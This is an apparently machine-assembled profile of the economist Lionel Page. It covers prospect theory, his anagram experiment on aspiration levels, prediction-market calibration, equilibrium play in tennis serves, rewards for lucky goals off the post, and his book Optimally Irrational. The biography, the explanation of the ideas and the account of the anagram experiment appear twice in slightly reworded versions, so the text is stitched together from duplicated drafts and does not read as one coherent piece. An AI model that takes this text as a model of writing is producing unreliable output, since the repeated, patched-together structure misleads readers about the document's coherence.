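# Lionel Page: behavioural economist and author of Optimally Irrational

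## Who is Lionel Page, and how did his career develop?

Lionel Page is a French-born economist who studies how people make decisions, alone and in groups. He is a professor at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, where he directs the Centre for Unified Behavioural and Economic Sciences, and he co-edits the *Journal of the Economic Science Association*, a journal of experimental economics. Cambridge University Press published his book *Optimally Irrational* in 2022, and he writes a Substack newsletter of the same name. His main argument is that many of the errors psychologists and economists have catalogued in human judgement are good solutions to the problems people actually face.

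### The ideas he works with

Most economics starts from a model of rational choice. A person in the model can compare any two options, ranks them consistently (someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water) and picks the best one available. When outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The model does not restrict what people want. As Page (2016) wrote in *The coming of age of behavioural economics*, a column for the Economic Society of Australia, economists judge only whether preferences are consistent, and "what is good for the agent is what the agent wants".

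Behavioural economics studies the same decisions using psychology and evidence of how people actually choose. Its researchers have catalogued many biases, which are systematic departures of choices or beliefs from what a standard model of rationality prescribes. A bias of this kind is a mistake only if the model captures everything that matters to the person. If the model leaves something out, a choice can count as biased and still serve the person well, and much of Page's later work concerns that possibility.

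The best-known behavioural model of risky choice is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In *The role of aspiration levels in educational choices*, Lévy-Garboua and Page (2009) introduced it with an example of Kahneman's. One investor learns that her wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, and another learns that hers has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. Most readers expect the second investor to be happier today, although she is much poorer. The standard model, which looks at total wealth, implies the opposite. In prospect theory, people value an outcome *x* by its distance from a reference point *r*, so its value is *v*(*x* − *r*).

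The function *v* gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. It also flattens out in both directions, so each further dollar matters less the further a person already is from the reference point. This flattening makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid losses. A sure gain of $50 feels better than an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the second $50 adds less than the first. But an even chance of losing $100 or nothing feels better than a sure loss of $50, because the second $50 lost hurts less than the first.

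Economists use game theory to study choices whose outcomes depend partly on what other people do. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If everyone in Australia drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right. Some equilibria require randomness. Suppose one child hides a coin in one of two hands and another child guesses which. The guesser can exploit any pattern in the hider's choices, and the hider can exploit any pattern in the guesses, so in equilibrium both choose left or right at random, with equal probability.

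Page tests such models partly in the laboratory, where researchers pay volunteers to make decisions under fixed rules and vary one feature between randomly formed groups. He also uses natural experiments, situations in which chance or an outside event separates otherwise similar cases. With David Savage and Benno Torgler, he studied how people take risks after large losses from a natural disaster. Their 2014 article is the most cited of his journal papers on EconPapers, an index of economic research (*Details about Lionel Page*).

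### Paris, London and the choices of pupils

Page studied at the École normale supérieure de Cachan and at ENSAE, a Paris graduate school of economics and statistics, according to the Economic Society of Australia's citation for its 2016 Young Economist Award. He began his doctorate around 2001. Page recalled in the 2016 column that behavioural economics was then on the fringe of the discipline, and that students curious about it were warned, "but you are assuming that agents are irrational". Page said Kahneman's Nobel Prize in 2002 brought the field a good deal of academic respectability.

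Page received his PhD from Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2007. By October 2006 he already listed the University of Westminster in London as his address. He was a research fellow there and also worked as a research associate at the University of Cambridge before he left for Australia.

His early research examined why children from poor and rich families make different choices about continuing their education even when they have equal marks. Some economists had argued that poorer families cannot easily borrow to pay for long studies. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon had proposed in 1973 that pupils compare their own success with that of their parents, so whether a diploma is a step up or down depends on what their parents achieved. Page (2005), in *Des inégalités sociales aux inégalités scolaires. Choix éducatifs et Prospect Theory*, used prospect theory to give Boudon's idea a foundation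 in economics.

Lévy-Garboua and Page illustrate the mechanism with two equally able pupils who finish high school. Each can go to university, which pays well but carries a risk of leaving without a diploma, or take a short vocational course with lower pay and almost no risk. For the pupil from a modest family, finishing high school is already an achievement, so both the vocational course and a university degree look like gains, and people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains. The pupil from a privileged family aspires to a university degree and takes that as the reference point. The vocational course then looks like a sure loss, and university is worth the risk to avoid it. The sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron had suggested that poorer pupils underestimate their chances at school, but this explanation holds even if both pupils judge their odds correctly.

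If attitudes to risk drive the gap between social classes, it should be largest among pupils whose success is uncertain, because very strong pupils are likely to succeed and very weak ones are unlikely to. Swedish data on 15-year-olds fit this prediction, as the gap is small at the lowest and highest grades and wide in the middle. The pattern is suggestive, but a shortage of money might also make families hesitate most when success is uncertain. Researchers cannot observe aspirations directly, and whatever raises them, such as good marks, usually affects choices in other ways too.

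An experiment gets around this by creating the reference point. For *Aspiration Levels and Educational Choices* (2007), Page, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette recruited 129 people in Montreal and Paris, with an average age of about 25, to solve anagrams in French. The task had 15 eight-minute stages, grouped into three levels of increasing difficulty that stood for primary, secondary and higher education, though the organisers never mentioned the parallel. Participants had to solve two-thirds of the anagrams in a level to pass it. After passing the first or second level, they could either stop and take their money or pay to go on.

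Sixty-three participants saw their payments as gains from zero. The other 66 were told that they had received 35 Canadian dollars at the start and would lose part of it if they finished early. The final amounts were identical.

| Highest level passed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain framing | +2 | +10 | +20 | +35 |
| Loss framing, from an initial 35 | −33 | −25 | −15 | 0 |

In the first decision, participants could keep $10 or continue, which would leave them with $20 if they succeeded and $4 if they failed. In the second, they could take a sure $20 or gamble on getting $35 or $11. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would accept either gamble, taken by itself, if the chance of success was above 37.5%. Under the standard model, the framing should not have affected participants' choices, because it doesn't change this threshold.

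Both women and men were more likely to continue under the loss framing. At the first decision, 68% of women continued under the gain framing and 83% under the loss framing; for men the shares were 91% and 97%. At the second decision, the share rose from 29% to 57% among women and from 58% to 78% among men. Page and colleagues estimated the effect of the loss framing at about 9 percentage points at the first decision and 25 at the second. These effects are sizeable, but only 44 people reached the second decision, and the raw difference at the first was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. When the two decisions are combined, the effect is significant at the usual 5% level.

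Prospect theory also implied that people facing losses would work harder, but average performance was the same under both framings. Men did better than women under the loss framing, while the sexes performed alike under the gain framing. Of the 18 people who completed all three levels, ten were men in the loss group. The researchers had not expected a difference between the sexes, so this result is tentative and needs further study.

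I would not treat the experiment as a test of the whole theory, because it changes the reference point only through wording. It is plausible, but only assumed, that a parent's diploma changes it in the same way. An evening of anagrams also has none of the stakes of a real degree.

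## Who is Lionel Page, and how did his career develop?

Lionel Page is a French-born economist who studies how people make decisions, alone and in groups. He is a professor at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, where he directs the Centre for Unified Behavioural and Economic Sciences, and he co-edits the *Journal of the Economic Science Association*, a journal of experimental economics. Cambridge University Press published his book *Optimally Irrational* in 2022, and he writes a Substack newsletter of the same name. He mainly argues that many of the apparent errors psychologists and economists have found in human judgement are good solutions to the problems people actually face.

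### The ideas he works with

Most economics starts from a model of rational choice. A person in the model can compare any two options, ranks them without contradiction (someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water) and picks the best one. When outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The model doesn't restrict what people want. Page (2016) wrote in *The coming of age of behavioural economics*, a column for the Economic Society of Australia, that economists judge only whether preferences are consistent, and "what is good for the agent is what the agent wants".

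Behavioural economics studies the same decisions but draws on psychology and evidence of how people actually choose. Its researchers have documented many biases, meaning systematic departures of choices or beliefs from what a standard model of rationality prescribes. A bias is a mistake only if the model captures everything that matters to the person. Otherwise, a choice can count as a bias and still serve the person well, and much of Page's later work depends on that possibility.

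The best-known behavioural model of risky choice is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Lévy-Garboua and Page (2009) introduced it with an example of Kahneman's in *The role of aspiration levels in educational choices*. One investor learns that her wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, and another learns that hers has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. Most readers expect the second investor to be happier today, although she is much poorer. The standard model, which is based on total wealth, implies the opposite. In prospect theory, people value an outcome *x* by its difference from a reference point *r*, so its value is *v*(*x* − *r*).

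The function *v* gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. It also flattens out in both directions, so each further dollar gained or lost matters less the further a person already is from the reference point. People therefore prefer a sure gain of $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the second $50 adds less than the first. But they would rather take an even chance of losing $100 or nothing than a sure loss of $50, because the second $50 lost hurts less than the first.

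When an outcome also depends on what other people do, economists use game theory. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If everyone in Australia drives on the left, no single driver does better by moving to the right. Some equilibria require randomness. When one child hides a coin in one hand and another guesses which, either could exploit a pattern in the other's choices, so in equilibrium both choose left or right at random, with equal probability.

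Page tests such models partly in the laboratory, where researchers pay volunteers to make decisions under fixed rules and vary one feature between randomly formed groups. He also uses natural experiments, real situations in which chance or an outside event affects some cases but not other similar ones. In a 2014 article with David Savage and Benno Torgler, he studied how people take risks after large losses from a natural disaster. It is the most cited of the journal papers listed on his page in EconPapers, an index of economic research.

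### Paris, London and the choices of pupils

Page studied at the École normale supérieure de Cachan and at ENSAE, a Paris graduate school of economics and statistics, according to the Economic Society of Australia's citation for its 2016 Young Economist Award. He began his doctorate around 2001. Behavioural economics was then on the fringe of economics, Page recalled in the 2016 column, and students curious about it heard the warning "but you are assuming that agents are irrational". In Page's account, Kahneman's 2002 Nobel Prize brought the field a good deal of academic respectability.

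He received his PhD from Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2007. By October 2006 he was already giving the University of Westminster in London as his address. He was a research fellow there and also a research associate at the University of Cambridge before he left for Australia.

In his early research, Page studied why children from poor and rich families make different choices about continuing their education even when they have the same marks. One explanation is that poorer families cannot easily borrow to pay for long studies. Another, proposed by the French sociologist Raymond Boudon in 1973, is that pupils compare their own success with that of their parents, so the same diploma is a step up for one child and a step down for another. Page (2005), in *Des inégalités sociales aux inégalités scolaires. Choix éducatifs et Prospect Theory*, used prospect theory to give Boudon's idea a theoretical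 foundation.

Lévy-Garboua and Page illustrate the mechanism with two equally able pupils who have finished high school. Each can go to university, which pays well but may end without a diploma, or take a short vocational course with lower pay and almost no risk. For the pupil from a modest family, finishing high school is already an achievement, so the vocational course looks like a gain, and people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains. The pupil from a privileged family takes a university degree as the reference point, so the vocational course looks like a sure loss, and university is worth the risk to avoid it. The sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron had suggested that poorer pupils underestimate their chances at school, but this explanation does not require anyone to misjudge their chances.

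If attitudes to risk explain the difference, it should be largest among pupils whose success is in doubt, since very strong and very weak pupils face little uncertainty. In Swedish data on 15-year-olds, the gap between social classes is indeed small at the lowest and highest grades and wide in the middle. This suggests that attitudes to risk matter, though a family short of money might also hesitate most when success is uncertain. Researchers cannot observe aspirations directly, and things that raise them, such as good marks, usually affect choices in other ways too.

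An experiment avoids this problem by creating the reference point. For *Aspiration Levels and Educational Choices*, Page, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette (2007) recruited 129 people in Montreal and Paris, with an average age of about 25, to solve anagrams in French. The task had 15 eight-minute stages, divided into three increasingly difficult levels that stood for primary, secondary and higher education. The organisers never mentioned the parallel with schooling. Participants had to solve two-thirds of the anagrams in a level to pass it. After the first and second levels, those who had passed could stop and take their money or pay to go on.

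Sixty-three participants saw their payments presented as gains from zero. The other 66 were told that they had received C$35 at the start and would lose part of it if they finished early. Before the cost of continuing, the payments were the same in both groups.

| Highest level passed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain framing | +2 | +10 | +20 | +35 |
| Loss framing, from an initial 35 | −33 | −25 | −15 | 0 |

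At the first decision, a participant could keep $10, or continue and end with $20 after a success or $4 after a failure. At the second, they could keep a sure $20 or take a gamble that paid $35 or $11. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would accept either gamble, taken by itself, if the chance of success was above 37.5%. Under the standard model, the framing should not have affected participants' choices, because it doesn't change this threshold.

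More people continued under the loss framing. At the first decision, the share rose from 68% to 83% among women and from 91% to 97% among men. At the second, it rose from 29% to 57% among women and from 58% to 78% among men. Page and colleagues estimated the effect at about 9 percentage points at the first decision and 25 at the second. These effects are sizeable, but the analysis of the second decision rests on only 44 people, and the raw difference at the first was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. The combined result for the two decisions is significant at the usual 5% level.

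Prospect theory also implied that people facing losses would work harder, but average performance was the same under both framings. Men did better than women under the loss framing, while the sexes performed alike under the gain framing. Ten of the 18 people who completed all three levels were men in the loss group. The researchers had not expected a difference between the sexes, so the finding needs to be replicated before others rely on it.

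The experiment also leaves half of the theory untested, because it moves the reference point by wording alone. The idea that a parent's diploma moves it in the same way is plausible but remains an assumption, and a session of anagrams has none of the stakes of a real degree. Page nonetheless drew practical conclusions from his early work. According to the French education site Café pédagogique, he recommended mixing pupils of different backgrounds in the same schools and making them choose their track later. Lévy-Garboua and Page added that tracing inequality to individual choices does not justify it, since social position shapes the preferences behind those choices. They also cited work by Luis Rayo and Gary Becker in which reference points are evolutionarily optimal, the kind of argument Page later made throughout *Optimally Irrational*.

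### Brisbane, Sydney and Brisbane again

Page joined Queensland University of Technology (QUT), in Brisbane, in 2010. From 2012 to 2014 he held two research fellowships there, one from the Australian Research Council (Discovery Early Career) and one from the Queensland government (Smart Futures). He began leading the Queensland Behavioural Economics group (QuBE) in 2015, according to Research Data Australia's *Professor Lionel Page*.

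The Economic Society of Australia gave him its Young Economist Award in 2016. The prize, which dates from 2006, goes to an Australian economist under forty for a significant contribution to economic thought, economic knowledge or public policy, according to the Australian National University's *2024 ESA Young Economist Award*. In its citation, the Society highlighted his classroom experiments on how students perceive their teachers' biases and his research on elections and prediction markets. After the award he gave a lunchtime seminar, which Queensland Economy Watch announced in *Young Economist Award winner Lionel Page to explain how people can be "optimally irrational"* (2016). He used the same phrase as the title of his book six years later.

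In his column of the same month, Page discussed a poll in which 33 of 34 Australian economists agreed that behavioural economics offers new and useful insights, but he was more interested in what the field had not yet worked out. Governments had taken up "nudges", changes in how officials present a choice, such as telling people that most citizens pay tax on time. A traditional economist can advise people without any theory of what is good for them, by helping them get what they want. This approach fails when what people want depends on how someone presents the options, so he argued that behavioural economists must spell out what they count as good for a person.

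By February 2019 Page was a professor at the University of Technology Sydney and an associate editor of two journals, *Theory and Decision* and *Behavioural Public Policy*, according to his profile on the Economic Society's expert panel, *Lionel Page* (2019). He had moved to his current post at the University of Queensland by 2022, as his School of Economics profile there, *Professor Lionel Page*, describes *Optimally Irrational* as forthcoming that year. He has also been an associate researcher at CIRANO, a Montreal research centre, since 2010. CIRANO's biography, *Lionel Page*, still lists him as head of QuBE, but this looks out of date because QUT's *Adjunct Professor Lionel Page* notes that he no longer holds a position at that university.

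The centre Page directs brings together economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians, who share a laboratory for behavioural experiments, according to the University of Queensland's *Centre for Unified Behavioural and Economic Sciences*. The centre seems to have been renamed. In August 2023, Behavioral Grooves' podcast page *Imperfectly Perfect* (2023) listed him as director of the university's Behavioural and Economic Science Cluster, and by late 2025 Page (2025) was using the present name on his Bluesky profile. He edits the *Journal of the Economic Science Association* with Astrid Hopfensitz of EMLyon Business School, and both terms run to 2028, according to the Economic Science Association's *Current members of the Executive Committee*.

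The University of Queensland's research page *Professor Lionel Page* lists 75 works by him from 2005 to 2026. He continued to study education, including whether being older or younger than one's classmates has lasting effects, and has written regularly on voting. He has also used data from betting markets and professional sport to study how people form beliefs and compete. With John Coates and other colleagues, he studied how the stress hormone cortisol shifts people's willingness to take financial risks. More recently, he has worked on a field experiment that paid electric-car owners to charge at midday, and he holds a grant until 2028 for research on the economics of misinformation in social media.

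## What has his research found about markets, games and luck?

Betting markets and professional sport let Page study people making familiar decisions with a lot at stake, which the anagram experiment did not. They also produce enormous amounts of data, so he and his co-authors could look for departures from theory too small to show up among 129 volunteers.

### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and trades at 70 cents, observers can read the price as a 70% chance of victory. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), Page and Clemen examined markets that ran for more than about a month, because planners need forecasts well before the event.

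Their theory starts from the return a trader gives up while waiting for a contract to pay out. Suppose she can earn 5% a year elsewhere and believes that an event a year away has a 95% chance of happening. A contract that pays $1 if it happens will pay 95 cents on average, which is worth 0.95/1.05, or 90.5 cents, today, so she buys only below that price. To bet against the event, she puts up the difference between the price and $1, and collects $1 if the event doesn't happen. That bet pays 5 cents on average, worth 4.8 cents today, so she sells only above 95.2 cents. Between those two prices she doesn't trade. For an event with a 5% chance, the band runs from about 4.8 to 9.5 cents. If *p* is the price in dollars, *q* the trader's belief and *b* the discounting factor (here 1.05), she stays out whenever 1 − (1 − *p*)*b* < *q* < *pb*.

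Both bands lie mostly on the side nearer 50%, so a price can be too close to the middle and someone who knows the true odds still won't correct it. This doesn't explain why the price would move there. For a contract at 80 cents, again with a 5% rate and a year to wait, would-be buyers who put the chance between 80% and 84% drop out, as do would-be sellers who put it between 79% and 80%. If beliefs are spread evenly around the price, four times as many buyers as sellers drop out. But a seller stakes only 20 cents a contract to a buyer's 80, and so trades four times as many contracts on the same budget. Demand and supply therefore fall by the same amount.

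When the price is above 50%, more traders have beliefs just above it than just below it, so waiting costs drive out more demand than supply and the price falls. Page and Clemen show that this holds for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of beliefs. Without discounting, a market of traders with equal budgets clears at 0.80 only when 80% of them are buyers, so the typical trader must think the event is more than 80% likely. Beliefs therefore peak above the price. When the price is below 50%, the opposite happens and the price rises.

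The data came from Intrade, an online exchange, and covered 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on sport, politics and events such as the Academy Awards. Markets on the same election or prize are not independent, so Page and Clemen grouped them into 597 competitions. They sampled ten transactions from each competition to stop the busiest ones dominating, then estimated how often events at each price happened.

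| Price | Frequency, all markets | Frequency, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.80 | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Contracts on unlikely events were overpriced and those on likely events underpriced, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before expiry, while prices closer to expiry were reasonably accurate. It also persisted long enough to trade on. A simple rule suggested by the older half of the data, buying at prices above 0.50 and selling at prices below it, returned 9.55% on average in the newer half, although a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing from it.

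That rate is high, and impatience probably isn't the whole explanation. Political contracts priced at 80 cents paid off 92.8% of the time, an average return of 16%, which is far more than ordinary interest. Page and Clemen suggest that active bettors place a high value on having money free to bet again. Intrade did pay interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained. Under their model, nobody would trade above 95.2 cents in the 5% example, yet people traded long-dated contracts at such prices, and prices near 0 and 1 were well calibrated. The model also doesn't explain why the bias was worse in political markets, though some political traders may have wanted to move the price.

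The bias could have other causes. People may overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory also holds, and prices may become more accurate near expiry because more is known by then. I think the bias is well established for Intrade in those years, but its cause is much less certain.

*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) tracked live prediction markets during basketball games to examine how quickly prices reflect news. Prices moved too little at first after events on court, then drifted further in the direction of the news. The initial response to striking events, such as three-point shots and changes of lead, was less complete in markets with little trading. The gap between buying and selling prices made it hard for traders to profit from the drift. Page and Clemen found no significant effect of trading volume on calibration, but the results are compatible because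 a price can lag behind a game without being systematically wrong about events months away.

### What traders know and what prices reveal

Much of the appeal of prediction markets is that they might combine what different people privately know. This is hard to check on a real exchange, because researchers rarely know what information each trader had. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) used many experimental markets in which they could observe precisely how much information the traders held. They then developed a method to estimate how much of that information the price reflected.

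Prices in the experimental markets almost completely reflected public information, which everyone in the market has, but less than 50% of private information. Roughly speaking, if the traders' combined private information justified a price rise of $10, the price would rise by less than $5. The markets were therefore close to semi-strong efficiency, in which prices reflect all public information, but far from strong efficiency, in which they reflect private information as well.

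Other laboratory studies have had similar results. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several experiments with substantial mispricing in markets where traders held different pieces of information. It also cites a 2017 comparison of 261 forecasts on economic and policy events, in which prediction markets were more accurate than the average answer in polls of forecasters. A market can therefore miss much of what its traders know and still predict events more accurately than the average of their opinions.

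If prices reflect only part of the evidence, they will tend to stay too near the middle, even when traders don't mind waiting. Page and Clemen cite a theoretical model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen that implies this. Underreaction could therefore explain some of the bias in the Intrade data that Page and Clemen attribute to discounting. The 50% figure comes from a laboratory experiment, and the share of private information that reaches prices on a stock exchange could be quite different, because professional investors spend heavily on finding such information and trading on it.

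### Tennis serves and equilibrium

A tennis server wants to be unpredictable, much like the child hiding a coin, but the two sides need not be equally good. Suppose the server wins the following share of points in an invented game:

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 50% | 80% |
| Serve right | 70% | 50% |

If the server goes left with probability *s*, she wins 0.5*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*) of the points when the receiver guesses left and 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) when the receiver guesses right. These are equal at *s* = 0.4, so by serving left 40% of the time, she wins 62% of points whichever way the receiver guesses. She serves left less often than right, even though an unexpected serve to the left is her best shot, because a sensible receiver guards that side more.

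By guessing left 60% of the time, the receiver holds the server to 62% of points on both sides. If he guessed left only half the time, the server would win 65% of points when serving left and 60% when serving right, and could win more by serving left more often. Equal win rates on the two sides are therefore evidence that the receiver is mixing correctly, but not that the server's own 40% is right, since checking that would require data on the receiver's guesses.

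Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, applied this reasoning to 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. Hawk-Eye, a computerised ball-tracking system, had recorded where each serve bounced. They divided each match by server, by first or second serve, and by the side of the court the player served from. This gave them thousands of small games, each like the one in the table. They compared win rates on serves to the left and right in each game, then tested whether the differences across all the games were larger than chance would produce.

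Their statistical test includes a random draw, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. The table gives the share of runs that rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. A low figure means the data fit equilibrium well.

| | First serves | Second serves |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.01% | 2.58% |
| Women | 44.73% | 16.01% |

The men's result is impressive because the test can detect small errors. In a simulation of 7,000 games with 30 serves each, receivers should have guarded the left two-thirds of the time. When they guarded it 65% of the time, the server's win rates on the two sides differed by only 0.75 percentage points, but the test still rejected equilibrium in 85% of cases. The women's departures from equilibrium also look small. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, women won 57.9% of points when serving left and 56.6% when serving right; the men's figures were 65.0%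 and 64.7%. Students playing a card game in a well-known 1987 experiment did much worse. Every run of the test rejected equilibrium for them, even with only 5,250 decisions.

Skill accounts for part of the difference among women. First-serve win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver was ranked 17th (the median in the data) or better, but the test decisively rejected equilibrium when she was ranked lower. For men, win rates were consistent with equilibrium both above and below the median receiver ranking. Gauriot and colleagues conjecture that the men's game eliminates more of the poor receivers. Men's first serves average 160 km/h, compared with 135 km/h for women's, and male servers win 64% of points, compared with 58% for female servers. A man who guards the wrong side too often may therefore not last long enough at the top to appear in the data, whereas a woman with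 the same weakness can make up for it in the rally.

Equilibrium also requires each serve to be independent of the last, and even the men did not meet this condition. Both men and women switched sides too often, as people commonly do when they try to look random. For players who serve left and right equally often overall, the estimates imply that the chance of a serve to the right being followed by another to the right is 41.8% for men and 34.1% for women. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no significant difference among women.

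Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) judge the professionals less favourably in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. They used a different database, added serves aimed at the receiver's body, and also looked at the chance of winning the whole service game. They rejected the prediction that every serving strategy gives the same chance. For most elite servers, they calculated a strategy that would significantly raise the probability of winning. However, their model partly justifies switching, because a server has good reason to vary the direction if the receiver returns a serve better after just facing one to the same place.

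These findings are compatible, because men's win rates on serves to the left and right can be nearly equal on average while a server could still gain by taking account of the score or previous serves. Gauriot and colleagues have strong evidence that servers can gain little against male receivers by simply favouring left or right, but they don't establish that professionals play the whole game optimally.

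### Goals off the post

Football shots that hit the post offer an unusually clean way to separate luck from skill, because a few centimetres decide whether they go in and no player controls the ball that finely. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) used such shots to test whether evaluators reward players for a lucky bounce. According to their article in The Conversation, they collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 stayed out. They matched each goal with misses struck from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch.

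The scorers and the unlucky players showed no visible difference in skill or performance, but sports journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Fans also rated them higher, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). The advantage was greater when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was up and coming rather than established.

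Economists' benchmark for this is the informativeness principle of Bengt Holmström, who won the Nobel Prize in 2016. It holds that an employer who cannot observe effort or ability directly should reward results only to the extent that they are evidence of effort or ability. A goal normally is such evidence, but a goal off the post provides almost no more of it than a near-identical miss, so the extra reward is for luck.

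The ratings may not reflect a mistake, because a journalist may be recording what a player contributed to the result, and a lucky goal counts as much as any other. Playing time is harder to explain this way, because the coach is choosing players for a future match. Gauriot and Page found that neither better play after the goal nor better expected performance in the next match explained the effect, which counts against the idea that coaches were rightly responding to a boost in confidence. Evaluators seem to reward up-and-coming players more because they should learn more from each match about someone they barely know, even though a lucky goal carries almost no information.

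Gauriot and Page suspect that the same error is common outside sport. They point to a study of young researchers in the Netherlands, in which those who narrowly won a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out. That comparison is less clear-cut, because the grant also gave winners money and time, although they did not publish more in the following years.

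Later studies support the broader claim. In *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, Ferguson (2025) compared professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches cut their ratings sharply after a narrow loss, and player turnover tripled. Hong and Henrich (2026) also found in experiments that people underestimate the part chance plays in success and failure (*Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*).

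Tennis players' and football coaches' careers both depend on these decisions, so strong incentives alone cannot explain why the players come close to the theory while the coaches are misled by a bounce. Feedback may matter more. A receiver who leans too far to one side loses points to an opponent who notices, and can correct the mistake during the match. A coach who picks the lucky scorer never sees how the game would have gone with the other player. The tennis data fit this account, since receivers strayed furthest from equilibrium in the women's game, where serves are slower and a wrong guess does less harm. However, none of these studies tested it directly.

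## What does Optimally Irrational argue, and how well does the argument hold?

In *Optimally Irrational*, Page (2022) argues that many apparent mistakes are good solutions to practical problems. Football coaches who reward a player for a lucky bounce do seem to be making a plain mistake, but Page doesn't claim that every bias is a good solution, so a few real errors don't refute his argument. He does have to make the case for each bias separately, though.

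### The argument

The book relies on a distinction between two meanings of "rational". Economists use the word for consistent choice, while in everyday speech a rational person has good sense and acts in ways that suit her situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the modern economic meaning to work in the 1940s by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Paul Samuelson, which shifted economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose.

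Page borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which the two meanings conflict. John invites Jane home for a drink, and she is tempted to accept. When he mentions that he can also offer her cocaine, she decides to go home. Jane never wanted cocaine, so under the usual consistency rules the extra option should not affect her choice between a drink and going home. Yet few people would call her foolish, because she has learned something from the offer about John and the evening ahead.

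An economist could restore consistency by treating "a drink with John" and "a drink with John, who has cocaine" as different options. But anyone free to redescribe the options after seeing the choice can make almost any behaviour look consistent.

People also have limited time, attention and memory. Suppose a woman looking for a flat has found a decent one, and another viewing would take time she values at $50. If the viewing has a one-in-ten chance of turning up a flat worth $300 more to her, it gains her $30 on average, so she should stop looking. She will probably miss the best flat in the city, but settling for a decent one is a good rule of thumb once the time spent searching is counted.

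Page uses evolution to identify the problem a behaviour solves, which he needs to know before he can judge how well the behaviour solves it. Natural selection favoured tendencies that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so a researcher can ask how a puzzling tendency might have helped them. Page also asks how humans could have lasted this long if their judgement were as bad as some accounts of biases suggest. Human survival rules out only gross incompetence, since a species can survive with plenty of flaws if its competitors do no better.

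An outline of the book, then announced for 2021 with the subtitle *The Hidden Benefits of Bad Instincts*, summarises the method: biases make sense as answers to optimisation problems once the problems are properly posed. The outline begins with *homo economicus*, the calculating, self-interested person of textbook economics. The chapters on individual decisions cover mental shortcuts, reference points, sensitivity to probability, randomness in choice and attitudes to time, and those on social interactions cover kindness, emotions, trust and reputation. The published version also has chapters called *Social Identity* and *Impression Management*, followed by *Selection of Delusion*.

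Page does not want to discard *homo economicus*. In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, he writes that "the enrichment of this model" often gives the best insight into how people behave.

### Why satisfaction depends on a reference point

Page's 2007 anagram experiment suggested that people choose differently when their reference point moves, but it did not explain why people have a reference point at all. To explain that, Page draws on economists, including Arthur Robson, Luis Rayo, Gary Becker and Nick Netzer, who asked what kind of satisfaction evolution would give a creature with limited perception.

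Suppose a person can tell apart only ten levels of payoff between 0 and 100. When two options fall on the same level, they feel equally good and she picks one at random. Suppose also that 80% of the payoffs she meets lie between 40 and 60, with 10% below and 10% above, and that payoffs are spread evenly within each range. The problem is where to put the ten levels.

If all the levels are 10 wide, only two of them cover the middle, where most of her choices are, and two options drawn at random feel the same 32.5% of the time. If eight levels cover the middle instead, each of those is 2.5 wide, and a single level 40 wide covers each end. She then judges common choices more finely than rare ones. Because each level contains 10% of payoffs, two options drawn at random feel the same only 10% of the time.

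| Number of levels below 40, from 40 to 60, and above 60 | Width in the middle | Width at the ends | Chance that two options feel the same | Average payoff lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 4 | 10 | 10 | 32.5% | 0.54 |
| 1, 8, 1 | 2.5 | 40 | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| 2, 6, 2 | 3.3 | 20 | 11.7% | 0.09 |

In a 2001 model, Robson assumed that evolution minimises the number of mistakes, which makes every level equally likely, as in the middle row. Netzer pointed out in 2009 that confusing 5 with 35 is a worse mistake than confusing 50 with 52. Minimising the average loss, rather than the number of mistakes, moves a few levels back towards the ends, as in the bottom row. In both models, most of the levels are where most of the choices are.

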